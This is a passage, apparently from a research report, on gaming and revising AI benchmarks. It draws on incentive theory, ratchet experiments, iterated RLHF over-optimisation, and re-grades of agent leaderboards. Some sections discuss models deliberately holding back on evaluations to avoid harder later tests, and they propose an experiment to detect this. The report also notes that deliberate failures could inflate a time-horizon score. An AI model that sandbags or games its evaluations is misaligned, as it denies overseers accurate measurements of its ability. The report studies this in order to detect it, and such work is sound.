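
k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

With 400 tasks, a 10% correction each round and the pass-or-fail system above (σ = 0.4), k* is about 2.7. But a score based on three tasks has a standard deviation of 23 points, which makes it useless for comparing AI systems. k* is so low because the formula gives equal weight to the variance of the score and the loss from narrow preparation. A regulator that has to tell two systems apart would give the variance much more weight and draw many more tasks.

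Truong and colleagues simulated the game using results for 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark. They fitted eight underlying skills to the data and gave the evaluator only the 90 tasks, out of 400, that used four of those skills. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its mix of tasks. With corrections of 10% or 20% per round, the loss rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which they think many benchmarks do by default. The developers were simulated too, and only divided a fixed budget among skills. The correction rates may also be optimistic, since HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

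### Hiding the weights from a developer that dislikes risk

Secrecy can lead people to spread their effort across more tasks, even when the evaluator can test all of them. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled an agent who does two tasks for a principal. One type of agent finds the first task easier and the other type finds the second easier, and only the agent knows their own type. Effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other. If the principal publishes equal pay for both, the agent works only on the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would help, but the principal doesn't know which one that is. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear pay rules can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

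In one model, the solution is for the principal to commit, before the agent starts work, to a coin toss between two pay rules, each favouring a different task. An agent who does only one task might be paid under the rule that favours the other, so a risk-averse agent divides effort between the two.

Suppose one task costs the agent 20% more than the other, and the coin decides which task is paid at a rate of 1 and which is unpaid. A risk-neutral agent would do only the cheaper task. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the paper's formulas give efforts of 0.31 on the cheaper task and 0.12 on the costlier one. With a coefficient of 4, the efforts are 0.23 and 0.19.

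The principal has to pay the agent more for taking on the extra risk, and sometimes a better balance between the tasks isn't worth the extra pay. Published rules work better than the coin toss if the principal already knows which task is easier for the agent, if the agent barely minds risk, or if the principal has little need for balance. The coin toss is most attractive when the agent only slightly prefers one task and the principal needs both done.

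Ederer and colleagues found that the effect is similar if the principal makes no commitment and picks the pay rule afterwards. In their model, the agent expects the principal to choose late, and the principal does not announce one rule and then apply another, so the result does not support surprise revisions.

These results apply only partly to AI developers. Truong and colleagues' result requires a developer with roughly the right beliefs about what matters, while Ederer and colleagues' requires one that dislikes risk. A large company that releases several models a year can probably withstand one bad result, so its insurance motive may be weak. A small company whose funding depends on a single evaluation would have a strong one, but would also suffer most from the uncertainty.

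Publishers of university rankings also have to decide how much of their method to disclose. According to Ederer and colleagues, law schools responded to the published weights in the *U.S. News* ranking by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would begin to withhold some key details of its method.

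### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

Even a secret test leaks information if developers can submit to it repeatedly and see their scores, as they can in a typical machine-learning competition. They can submit random answers, keep the submissions that happen to beat chance, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on the test but are still guesses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule for publishing scores that limits how much participants can gain this way.

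For each submission, the evaluator does the following:

1. It measures the submission's error on the hidden test.
2. If the error beats the participant's best published error by more than a set margin, it publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise it shows the old best error again.

A participant therefore learns very little from a submission that does not clearly improve on their previous best. With a margin of 0.01, an error rate can improve only about 100 times between 1 and 0, however many submissions the participant makes. The proof depends mainly on this limit, which keeps the number of possible histories small.

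Blum and Hardt measure how far the published best error can stray from the true one. With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder keeps this gap, with high probability, within a constant multiple of:

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The bound holds even for submissions designed to defeat the rule. Under ordinary scoring, the majority-vote attack produces a gap that grows as √(k/n). On a test of 4,000 items, ignoring constants, going from 100 to 1,000 submissions raises √(k/n) from 0.16 to 0.50, but raises the Ladder's expression only from about 0.15 to 0.16. The Ladder's weakness is that halving its bound takes roughly eight times as many items. No rule can achieve a bound of lower order than √(log k/n), so there may be room for improvement.

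Blum and Hardt also tried the rule on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, using a version that sets the margin by a statistical test. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. Participants had done little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the rule does not distort a ranking when nobody is gaming it. The evidence that the rule stops gaming comes from the proof and a simulated attack.

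The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times the data. An AI company that enters many variants of one model under different names has much the same advantage as a participant with many accounts.

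Slowing the leak lets an evaluator use a hidden test longer before replacing it. The Ladder can't fix a faulty grader, though, and correcting the grader could undo the Ladder's protection. Re-scoring every stored submission and publishing all the results would release the details the Ladder had withheld. The evaluator could instead replay the submissions in order under the corrected grader and publish only the clear improvements.

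### Influence over the new weights

So far the evaluator has chosen the new metric alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds firms that try to influence the choice. In its model, the weight of each benchmark item becomes:

ω = ω⁰ + λℓa

Here ω⁰ is the item's weight without lobbying, ℓ is how much the firm lobbies to influence the benchmark, a indicates whether the item favours that firm, and λ is how easily outsiders can sway the design. The firm pays for its lobbying and earns a reward that depends on its score. It gains more from lobbying when scores matter more for sales, regulation or reputation, and when the evaluator is easier to sway.

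Developers with the most uneven scores have the most to gain from influencing the new weights. Suppose a developer scores 80 on coding and 60 on translation, with equal weights, for a total of 70. Moving 10 percentage points of weight to coding raises the total to 72 with no change to the model. The gain is the shift in weight times the gap between the two scores, so a developer with equal scores gains nothing. A narrow metric encourages uneven development, which gives the developers it affects most the strongest reason to lobby over its replacement.

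If the cost of influence rises with the square of the effort, the shift in weights that a firm will pay for is proportional to λ². Making the evaluator half as easy to sway would then cut the distortion to a quarter. This is a strong argument for independent evaluators, but it depends on the assumption that cost is quadratic.

The lobbying model simplifies by assuming that the evaluator has no aims and doesn't resist, that the firm knows which items suit it, and that no rival lobbies for the opposite change. Two equally influential rivals with opposite strengths might cancel out each other's lobbying and waste their money. The data in *The Benchmark Ceiling* come from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators, and cover what those experts earn, so they don't test the model.

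According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, firms are more likely to influence a metric through the choice of items than through the numerical weights. A firm can press the evaluator to add items in areas where it is strong, or to retire early the items it fails. During a mid-period revision, it can do this by reporting faults selectively. Drawing items at random doesn't remove the problem, because firms can lobby over the list the evaluator draws from. A long consultation before a revision gives developers notice that helps them adapt, but it also gives them time to lobby.

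### Objections to secrecy and some replies

Secret tests are harder to game but also harder to check. Auditors found the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 because they could read and run them. If the tasks had been secret, developers would have seen only failures they couldn't explain. Outsiders also can't tell whether a revision to a secret test corrected a fault or favoured one company. This matters more when the evaluator sells data or advice to the companies it ranks.

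Over time, a secret test may also become familiar to companies that keep their models closed, while staying unknown to everyone else. An evaluator usually tests a commercial model through the company's own online service, so the company receives every question and could keep it for later training. If the evaluator runs an openly released model on its own machines, that model's developer doesn't receive the questions.

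As a compromise, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design (*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*). The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for judging an answer and the formula for the total score, while the design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The American SAT exam works roughly this way. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST, which has no commercial stake in the results, likewise tests face-recognition systems on secret images and publishes its protocols and error analyses.

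The proposal by Truong and colleagues is unclear about scoring, because it lists the grading rule and the formula for the total as content to hide but also calls for public scoring criteria. They justify hiding the formula by pointing to Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Its fixed public formula, they say, encourages companies to optimise for the Arena's ranking instead of general quality. But if the grading rule is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a revision is a correction. Publishing the grading rule and hiding only the questions and answers would probably preserve most of the protection against memorisation, though it would allow some tuning to the formula.

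*The Benchmark Ceiling* reaches a similar position with a model that includes both declining validity and renewal, such as the addition of new items. In this model, publishing items speeds up the loss of validity, while publishing procedures improves renewal by making the evaluator more accountable. The directions of both effects are assumed rather than established from data.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open benchmark loses 30% of its validity each period and regains 20 points. It settles at 20/0.3, or about 67. A hidden benchmark with a 10% loss and the same renewal would settle at 200. But if secrecy made the evaluator careless and renewal fell to 5 points, the hidden benchmark would settle at 50, below the open one. Hiding the items is better only if renewal stays above about 6.7 points. The model leaves out the faults that outsiders find in public items, and including them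 would strengthen the case for openness.

Supporters of full openness would rather keep adding new tasks than hide the old ones. That works where tasks are easy to write, but writing difficult ones takes experts, who are scarce. Supporters of full secrecy think an uncontaminated score matters more than the ability to reproduce it. Truong and colleagues answer that hiding the questions isn't enough, because evaluators must also keep replacing them and limit how often each model sees them.

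Delayed disclosure can allow some outside checks. An evaluator can release each set of tasks once it stops using them, although that is too late for a developer that has already lost business over a wrong score. At the start of the period, it can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden tasks, a short code that will no longer match them if anyone alters them. When the evaluator releases the tasks, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that it didn't swap them. If the evaluator corrected a task during the period, it would need to publish a new fingerprint and could include its reason for the change.

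## Experiments with moving targets

Experimenters have studied moving targets in two settings. Economists have paid people to work under terms that depend on their earlier results, to see whether they limit their effort. Machine-learning researchers have replaced the reward while an AI model is in training, to see whether its real quality keeps improving. People in the first kind of experiment can anticipate the revision, while a model in the second usually has no reason to act on it, so a result from one setting can't substitute for a result from the other.

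### Chinese managers as firms and planners

*Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999) turned the ratchet problem into a game between a firm and a central planner. The firm's productivity is high or low, and only the firm knows which. The firm chooses an output, which the planner sees before setting an easy or a tough contract. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, a productive firm may earn more by copying an unproductive one.

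The participants were Chinese students and managers, and the managers had faced this situation in their jobs. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, counts 10 sessions with students and 12 with managers from the textile industry. Everyone played 36 games, switching between the roles of firm and planner after every six. At standard pay, a firm could expect about 30 yuan from a game in which both types of firm settled on the same medium output. The managers and some of the students played for five times the standard pay, at a time when an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month.

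At first, most of the productive firms chose the output that would have suited them if the planner had already known their type. But planners gave easier contracts after low output, and with experience more of the productive firms held back. A sizeable number still didn't hold back in the last 12 games. Higher pay made students hold back more at the start, but the difference had gone by the end. Some sessions used neutral labels, while others used the terms firms, planners and contracts. The wording hardly affected students in the role of firms. Managers held back more in the later rounds when the wording matched their work, and as planners they tied their contracts more closely to output.

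People therefore seem to learn to hold back, and those who know the situation from their jobs do so more readily once they recognise it. A company that has dealt with one evaluator for years may have learned this better than a newcomer. Professional experience can also mislead. Fréchette describes an auction experiment in which seven of nine wool buyers failed to notice that prices fell sharply during each session, because in their own market such differences can reflect the quality of the wool.

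### A food stand for rent

Charness and colleagues reduced the problem to a single choice. Their 159 participants, mostly from French engineering and business schools, earned €14 on average. Some played firms that rent out a campus food stand, and others played talented workers who rent it. Computer programs played the untalented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce.

In the first week the rent is 15 points, and a talented worker earns 35 from high output or 22.5 from low output. The firm sees the output but not the talent, and sets the rent for the next two weeks at 30 or 66. A talented worker then earns 70 at the low rent or 34 at the high one. Holding back by producing low output means earning 12.5 points less now but can mean earning 36 more later, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the high rent by more than about 35 percentage points (12.5/36). When each worker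 could deal with only one firm, holding back cut that chance by 81 percentage points, since firms charged the high rent after 92.5% of high outputs and 11.9% of low ones.

Participants first played five rounds with only one stage, so workers had no reason to hide talent. In the one-firm version, talented workers chose high output 65 times out of 70. Participants then played 20 rounds with two stages. Talented workers held back in the first stage in 171 of 280 cases, or 61%. In the second stage, when they again had no reason to hide talent, they chose high output 265 times out of 280. They clearly knew which output paid more in a single stage, so laziness or confusion about the payoffs can't explain most of the drop in first-stage output.

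The 61% comes from only 14 people. Nine almost always held back after the first few rounds, four never did, and one chose almost at random. An earlier version by Charness and colleagues shows the share rising from 48% in the first five rounds to between 63% and 68% in each later block of five. In a 1998 experiment they describe, most participants revealed their ability even when this hurt them, possibly because the game was harder to follow.

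The size of the effect also depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose. They made the second stage twice as long as the first, which raises the reward for hiding. At the rents firms actually charged, a talented worker gained about 16.5 points per round by hiding. If both stages had lasted one week and firms had responded in the same way, the gain would have been about 2 points.

### Two kinds of competition

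Charness and colleagues ran two more versions, one with two firms for every worker and one with two workers for every firm. The last two columns of the table combine the payoffs with how often firms charged each rent.

| Version | Talented workers who held back | High rent after high output | Points from showing talent | Points from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm per worker | 171 of 280 (61%) | 92% | 71.7 | 88.2 |
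| Two firms per worker | 0 of 180 | 30% | 103.8 | 92.5 at most |
| Two workers per firm | 19 of 164 (12%) | 94% | 67.4 | 56.8 |

The bottom row assigns zero points to rounds in which the firm approached the other worker first. This understates both totals, with the total for hiding talent too low by perhaps four or five points, but showing talent would still have the higher total if this were corrected.

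With two firms per worker, a firm that raised the rent usually lost the worker to its rival. Talented workers got at least one offer at the low rent in 174 of 180 cases, so they risked little by showing their ability.

With two workers per firm, showing talent was still no safer, because firms charged the high rent 94% of the time. Hiding it had become risky too, because firms turned first to the other worker in 37% of cases after low output, compared with 9% after high output, and often charged the high rent even after low output. Competition among workers eliminated most of the holding back, even though firms kept exploiting what they learned. An evaluator who sees developers competing hard therefore can't conclude that they regard its revisions as fair.

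### Replacing the reward between rounds of training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with a higher predicted reward. If the reward model stays fixed, the predicted reward almost always rises, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that quality by human standards improves only for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

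Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether replacing the reward model at intervals prevents it. They ran four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A much larger "gold" reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices.
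4. They trained the language model against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

The reward therefore changed three times, always between rounds. The researchers measured real improvement by having the gold model score answers to 2,000 instructions held out of training. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds. The models were small by current standards, with 410 million parameters for the language model, 70 or 160 million for the reward models and 7 billion for the gold model.

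The reward model turns a lead of d points into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer:

1/(1 + e^(−d))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% preference. Training also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, set at 0.0001 points per unit of distance (measured by KL divergence). At a distance of 200, the penalty is 0.02 points, equivalent to moving a preference from 50% to 50.5%. A penalty this light makes over-optimisation easy to observe, but perhaps also more severe than it would be under a heavier one.

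In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances as long as the researchers restarted the language model each round, whichever comparisons they used for the new reward model. Gains became small after the third round, and every variant still had some over-optimisation after the fourth.

A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons prevented the collapse, even though it had the same amount of data as the first reward model. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A sample drawn from all rounds, but no larger than the latest round, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. This suggests that keeping all the comparisons helped mainly by providing more data, rather than by covering old exploits.

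Averaging the old and new reward models gave no clear gain over using only the newest when the models were small. With larger reward models, combining their scores came close to the best method by the fourth round.

Each replacement reward model dealt with the answers the language model was already producing, but it began to diverge from the gold model again as training moved the language model further from those answers. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. According to Wolf and colleagues, the cycle would settle once a reward model stayed the same after the language model had trained against it and the researchers had retrained it. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point if, among other things, small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, so more rounds might not remove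 the remaining over-optimisation.

The results depended heavily on which model each round started from. Returning to the original language model each time was the most reliable method. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of earlier models brought steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A better metric doesn't by itself undo what a model has learned from a bad one. Similarly, a developer that has tuned a model to a faulty benchmark may have to spend time and computing power going back to an earlier version once the evaluator repairs the benchmark.

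The gold score is limited as evidence of real improvement because the gold model supplied the choices that trained every reward model. The experiment therefore shows only that successive reward models got closer to a fixed standard. Human judges can be inconsistent, and some answers mislead them. A reward model that learned those errors would appear to keep improving on this measure.

### Rubrics that grow

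A training reward can also come from a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model uses to score answers. Developers can add criteria as they notice new faults. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of revision for a rubric on emotional-support conversations. They wrote nine criteria, dropped two that overlapped with others, and let a language model propose changes to the remaining seven. The procedure accepted seven changes and rejected four over 11 generations, and stopped after four generations in a row without improvement. The final rubric had 11 criteria.

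The procedure accepts a change only if it raises the product of four quantities: how well the rubric separates models, how stable its scores are, how well it works on scenarios held back from the search, and how little its criteria overlap. Because these are multiplied, a large gain on one can't make up for a collapse in another. For example, the procedure rejected a change that would have reduced overlap by dropping a useful criterion. This protects against a rubric that looks good on a single measure of its own quality, though Huang and colleagues call it protection against gaming. They applied the seven-criterion version to 49 existing models and trained none of them on it, so the study can't show how a model would respond to a rubric that grows during training.

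In one of their results, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine original criteria fell by only 0.32. A training reward based on that average would have reflected little of the decline.

Adding criteria can make this worse. If all criteria count equally, going from 7 to 11 cuts the weight of each old one from 14.3% to 9.1%. A fall of 2.44 points on one criterion lowers a model's reward by 0.22 points instead of 0.35. The incentive to satisfy each old criterion weakens by more than a third, even though its wording hasn't changed. Giving the new criteria a separate share of the reward, or setting a minimum for each old one, would prevent some of this weakening.

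To test whether adding criteria during training helps, researchers could train three copies of a model with the same amount of computing. One copy would train on the original 7 criteria, another on a rubric that grows from 7 to 11, and the third on all 11 from the start. The third copy is necessary because the growing rubric might do better only because it has more criteria. People who hadn't seen the rubric could then judge the results. If the growing rubric did best, the timing of the revisions would have mattered.

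### Why holding back differs from exploiting a reward

A talented worker in the food-stand game compares earning 35 points in the first stage and 34 in the second, a total of 69, with earning 22.5 and then 70, a total of 92.5. Because the worker considers both stages together, a rent that the firm hasn't yet set can change what the worker does in the first stage.

The training objective used by Wolf and colleagues doesn't include the next reward model, so it gives the language model no incentive to influence later rewards. In each round, the algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the current reward, minus the penalty for distance. Even if a low score in round one would lead to an easier reward in round two, training would give no credit to the answers that caused the low score. A restarted model would also carry nothing from one round to the next.

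The two behaviours also look different in an evaluator's records. Holding back would appear as an oddly weak result from a capable system, and over-optimisation as a strong result that disappears when someone checks it another way.

The distinction depends on how developers train the model. If training added up rewards over several revisions, and the model's early results affected the later ones, holding back could be reinforced like any other successful behaviour. A capable model might also infer from its instructions, or from what it has read about evaluations, that a good result will lead to a harder test, and take this into account. Both are possible in principle, but neither is needed to explain the collapse and recovery that Wolf and colleagues observed.

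### Evidence that a model anticipates a revision

A low score just before a revision wouldn't be enough to show that a model anticipated it, because models fail for many reasons. A model's written remark that the test might change wouldn't be enough either, unless its results changed too. A better test might compare the same choice with and without a later stage, as the food-stand experiment did.

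Researchers could give copies of a model identical tasks with the same reward for success. They would tell one group that the score sets the difficulty of a later test, a second group that a coin toss sets it, and a third that no later test will follow. Anticipating a ratchet would lower scores only in the first group. The second group controls for the possibility that any mention of a later test might distract a model or make it more cautious, however the difficulty is set.

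Suppose the model succeeds in 70% of attempts in the first group and 80% in the second and third. With 400 attempts per group, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. The result would be stronger if the gap grew with the importance of the later test and disappeared when that test no longer mattered. Researchers would also have to show that the copies in the first group could still do the tasks, for instance by giving them the same tasks again with no later test.

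Even then, the model might be holding back because it has worked out the consequences, or because it is imitating stories about workers who hide their ability, which are common in language models' training text. Changing the payoffs so that a good score leads to an easier later test would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that responds to consequences should stop holding back, while one that imitates a story might continue. The score would be unreliable in both cases, but the remedies would probably differ.

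### From the laboratory to public evaluations

People decide whether to submit a model, delay it or send a weaker version, so the experiments with people are the better guide to how companies will respond to an expected revision. The training experiments are more useful for predicting what happens to a model once a company tunes it to a metric. A company can hold back and over-optimise at the same time, for example by training one model heavily on this year's benchmark while keeping a stronger one unreleased.

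Of the three food-stand versions, the one with two workers per firm looks most like a commercial leaderboard, where developers compete for customers. A compulsory safety test by a single regulator is closer to the version with one firm per worker, because the developer can't take its model to another regulator. In that version, 61% of choices concealed talent, but the figure won't apply to AI developers because it comes from 14 people playing for small stakes, with payoffs chosen to make hiding worthwhile.

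In the version with two firms per worker, workers stopped holding back because firms competed to offer them better terms. If benchmark operators competed for submissions in the same way, developers would have less reason to hide their models' strength, but the operators might also keep their targets low. Low targets could be harmless in a ranking of chatbots, but they would defeat the purpose of a safety test.

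Another difference is that only the firm that had employed the worker saw the first result in the food-stand game, while everyone can see a score on a public leaderboard. Other evaluators can then raise their own targets in response. None of these experiments measured whether the risk of higher targets outweighs a developer's wish to impress customers.

These experiments also left out most of what makes a mid-period revision difficult. The firms in the food-stand game changed the rent and never had to repair a faulty count of output. Wolf and colleagues repaired the measure, but nobody had relied on the old one. Researchers could get closer to a public evaluation by paying teams to build small AI systems for a benchmark with a known fault. They would then randomly vary whether the organiser corrects the fault, how much notice it gives and whether it re-scores earlier entries. Testing the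 systems on separate tasks would show whether the teams had improved their systems or only their scores.

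## Scoring the same systems under old and new rules

People and models in those experiments could respond when the metric changed. Researchers can also study a revision by holding behaviour fixed. They score previously tested systems under both the old and new rules and attribute the difference to the metric.

Scoring the same systems under old and new rules works best with a saved record of each attempt, because the new grader can then score exactly the same conversations. If the revision changes the wording of the tasks or the available tools, saved records are little use because the system made those attempts under different conditions. Researchers then have to run the same model again, and part of the difference in scores may come from chance.

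Re-grading saved records also gives a more precise comparison than scoring separate samples. Suppose re-grading 200 results turns 15 failures into passes and 5 passes into failures, which raises the score by 5 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of that size, with a success rate near 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points and the change could easily be noise. Because the same results are graded twice and only 20 change, the standard error is about 2.2 points (√20/200). This uncertainty applies only to how the new grader would treat other tasks, since the change on the 200 saved results is exact.

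Scoring the same systems under old and new rules shows who gains and who loses, but not what developers would have built under different rules. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2011), in *National research assessment exercises*, cite evidence that British academics published more papers when the 1992 national assessment emphasised quantity, then favoured higher-impact journals when the 1996 assessment emphasised quality. Re-scoring the earlier papers under the 1996 rules would not have revealed that change.

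### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

Liu installed four versions of τ²-bench's evaluation software and applied them to saved conversations, varying the grading code and the task data separately. The best-documented revision was the banking repair in release 1.0.1. The maintainers had warned that banking scores from before and after the release were not comparable, and had said that the grading fixes could only raise scores, except for one corrected answer that might turn a pass into a failure. Liu found that no passes became failures and that all the score changes came from the grading code.

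The repair still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions, because the old fault had not affected every system equally. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but gemini-3-flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. It must have overtaken about three others to get there, so it probably accounts for most of the reversals.

After the unflagged airline changes in release 1.0.0, 77 verdicts flipped, or 9.6% of the results. Individual models' scores moved less, by between −7 and +2.5 points, because gains and losses partly cancelled out, but gpt-4.1-mini and claude-3-7-sonnet still swapped places in the ranking.

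On the telecom tasks, re-grading produced wrong scores for some agents that had run in "solo" mode, in which the agent also uses the tools that normally belong to the simulated customer. The re-grading command detected this mode by checking for one agent name, but four files had a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, so every recorded call to one of them failed. The command printed warnings but raised no error, and it produced scores 59 to 82 points below the originals. One fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its recorded score, so the name check was clearly at fault. In early November 2026, the maintainers had not yet accepted a volunteer's fix.

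### Conversations that never reached the grader

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had a different problem. Its grader graded 98% of the airline attempts by Tool-Calling, a program written for this kind of test, but only about half of those by the general-purpose program. The grader runs only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general-purpose program usually sent a closing message and quit, and the customer often didn't send the signal.

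Liu replayed the general-purpose program's recorded actions and scored them by the test's own rule. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the program's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which brought it level with Tool-Calling overall. But it still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models that ran under both programs, down from eight. Each of its per-model scores rests on only 40 to 82 attempts, so the direction of the shift is more certain than any one model's gap.

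Most of the gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. The test passes these if the database ends up unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass them. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but each of the 23 newly passed attempts included the required change. Re-grading applies the published rule equally to both programs, but it doesn't make the rule a good one.

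Saved records can also mislead anyone who re-scores them. HAL's grader worked out the right answer by replaying the reference solution through the agent's environment, which added the grader's actions to the list of the agent's actions. This happened in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. In the first audit, Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. This missed 73 attempts where they appeared only in the middle, so Liu had to publish a correction too.

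Many of HAL's cost figures were also wrong because the software counted some model calls twice. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and accurate in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99. Because the size of the error varied between runs, it could change the order of the systems by cost.

Liu reported these problems on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced them on their own archive and added notes dated 5 October to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the general-purpose program's scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The maintainers also added warnings about the doubled costs and the grader's actions. In early November the scores and the archive were still unchanged. The maintainers responded quickly and openly, but the notes don't reach anyone who downloaded the data or copied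 a score before October. A column of corrected scores beside the originals would have helped more.

### Running GPT-4 again on a corrected benchmark

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes corrections to a benchmark of 690 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and sending emails. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. Re-grading GPT-4's old answers wouldn't have been enough, because some corrections changed what the model saw. For example, some instructions had said "more than" while the answer key used "less than", and a search limit of five results had made some counting tasks impossible.

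The eight-point gain is unlikely to be chance. Even between two independent runs on 690 tasks, the difference would have a standard error of only about 2.7 points. The gain amounts to about 55 tasks, and the corrections affected the wording, answers or grading of roughly 90 to 95. If the whole gain came from those 90 to 95 tasks, GPT-4 went from failing to passing on more than half of them. Some of the gain may have come from clearer tool descriptions, which could have helped on any task.

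GPT-4's original score, published in 2024, was lower still, at 43%. Styles and Miller had since replaced the program that connects the model to its tools, which probably explains much of the difference between 43% and 49%. They warn against comparing scores from 2024 with scores from 2026, but in their abstract they put GPT-4's 43% next to the 98% scored by Claude Fable 5, the best current model. If GPT-4 would now score 57%, 14 points of that 55-point rise, or about a quarter, come from changes in how they tested the models.

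### New tasks and a new trend

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and changed 53 others. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used open-source system.

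GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which means growth of 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. However, the two trends are based on slightly different sets of models.

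For models since 2024, estimated growth in time horizons is about tenfold a year on the old tasks and about seventeenfold on the new ones. A LessWrong post about the release, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, used its tenfold figure to argue that general AI may be a few years away. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The changes also vary too much between models for a single factor to convert old scores into new ones, whereas replacing the grader in the earlier example shifted scores by a roughly uniform 11.5 points.

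Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak evidence that the revision made little difference. As METR points out, those intervals account for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were already in the old one.

METR tried to separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the software by running some models under each combination. For OpenAI's o3, the estimated horizons in minutes were:

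| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software first lowers o3's horizon by 16 minutes, and the new tasks then add 41. Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and the new software then adds 3. The total increase is 25 minutes either way, but the amount attributed to the tasks depends on the order. Some of that difference is probably noise, because METR had to run the model again for each combination.

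Rerunning models also requires access to them. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It combined old estimates for early models with new estimates for later ones to draw a trend back to 2019. Evaluators who save complete records can at least re-grade a model that is no longer available.

### A correction to the statistics

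METR's next change, on 3 March 2026, involved no new runs. METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The old fitting procedure penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this inflated the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

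The penalty also lowered METR's other main measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time:

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, this gives 71 minutes when β is 0.6 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5. A flatter curve can therefore raise a strong model's score on one measure while lowering it on the other.

METR then tried other reasonable ways to score the same runs. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Several other choices also lowered the estimates for recent models, though most of these changes were within the wide confidence intervals.

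In another check, METR rescored Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon to about 9 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and for a model near the upper limit of the test, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. In principle, a developer could raise a strong model's 50% horizon by making it fail a few trivial tasks, though this would lower its 80% horizon.

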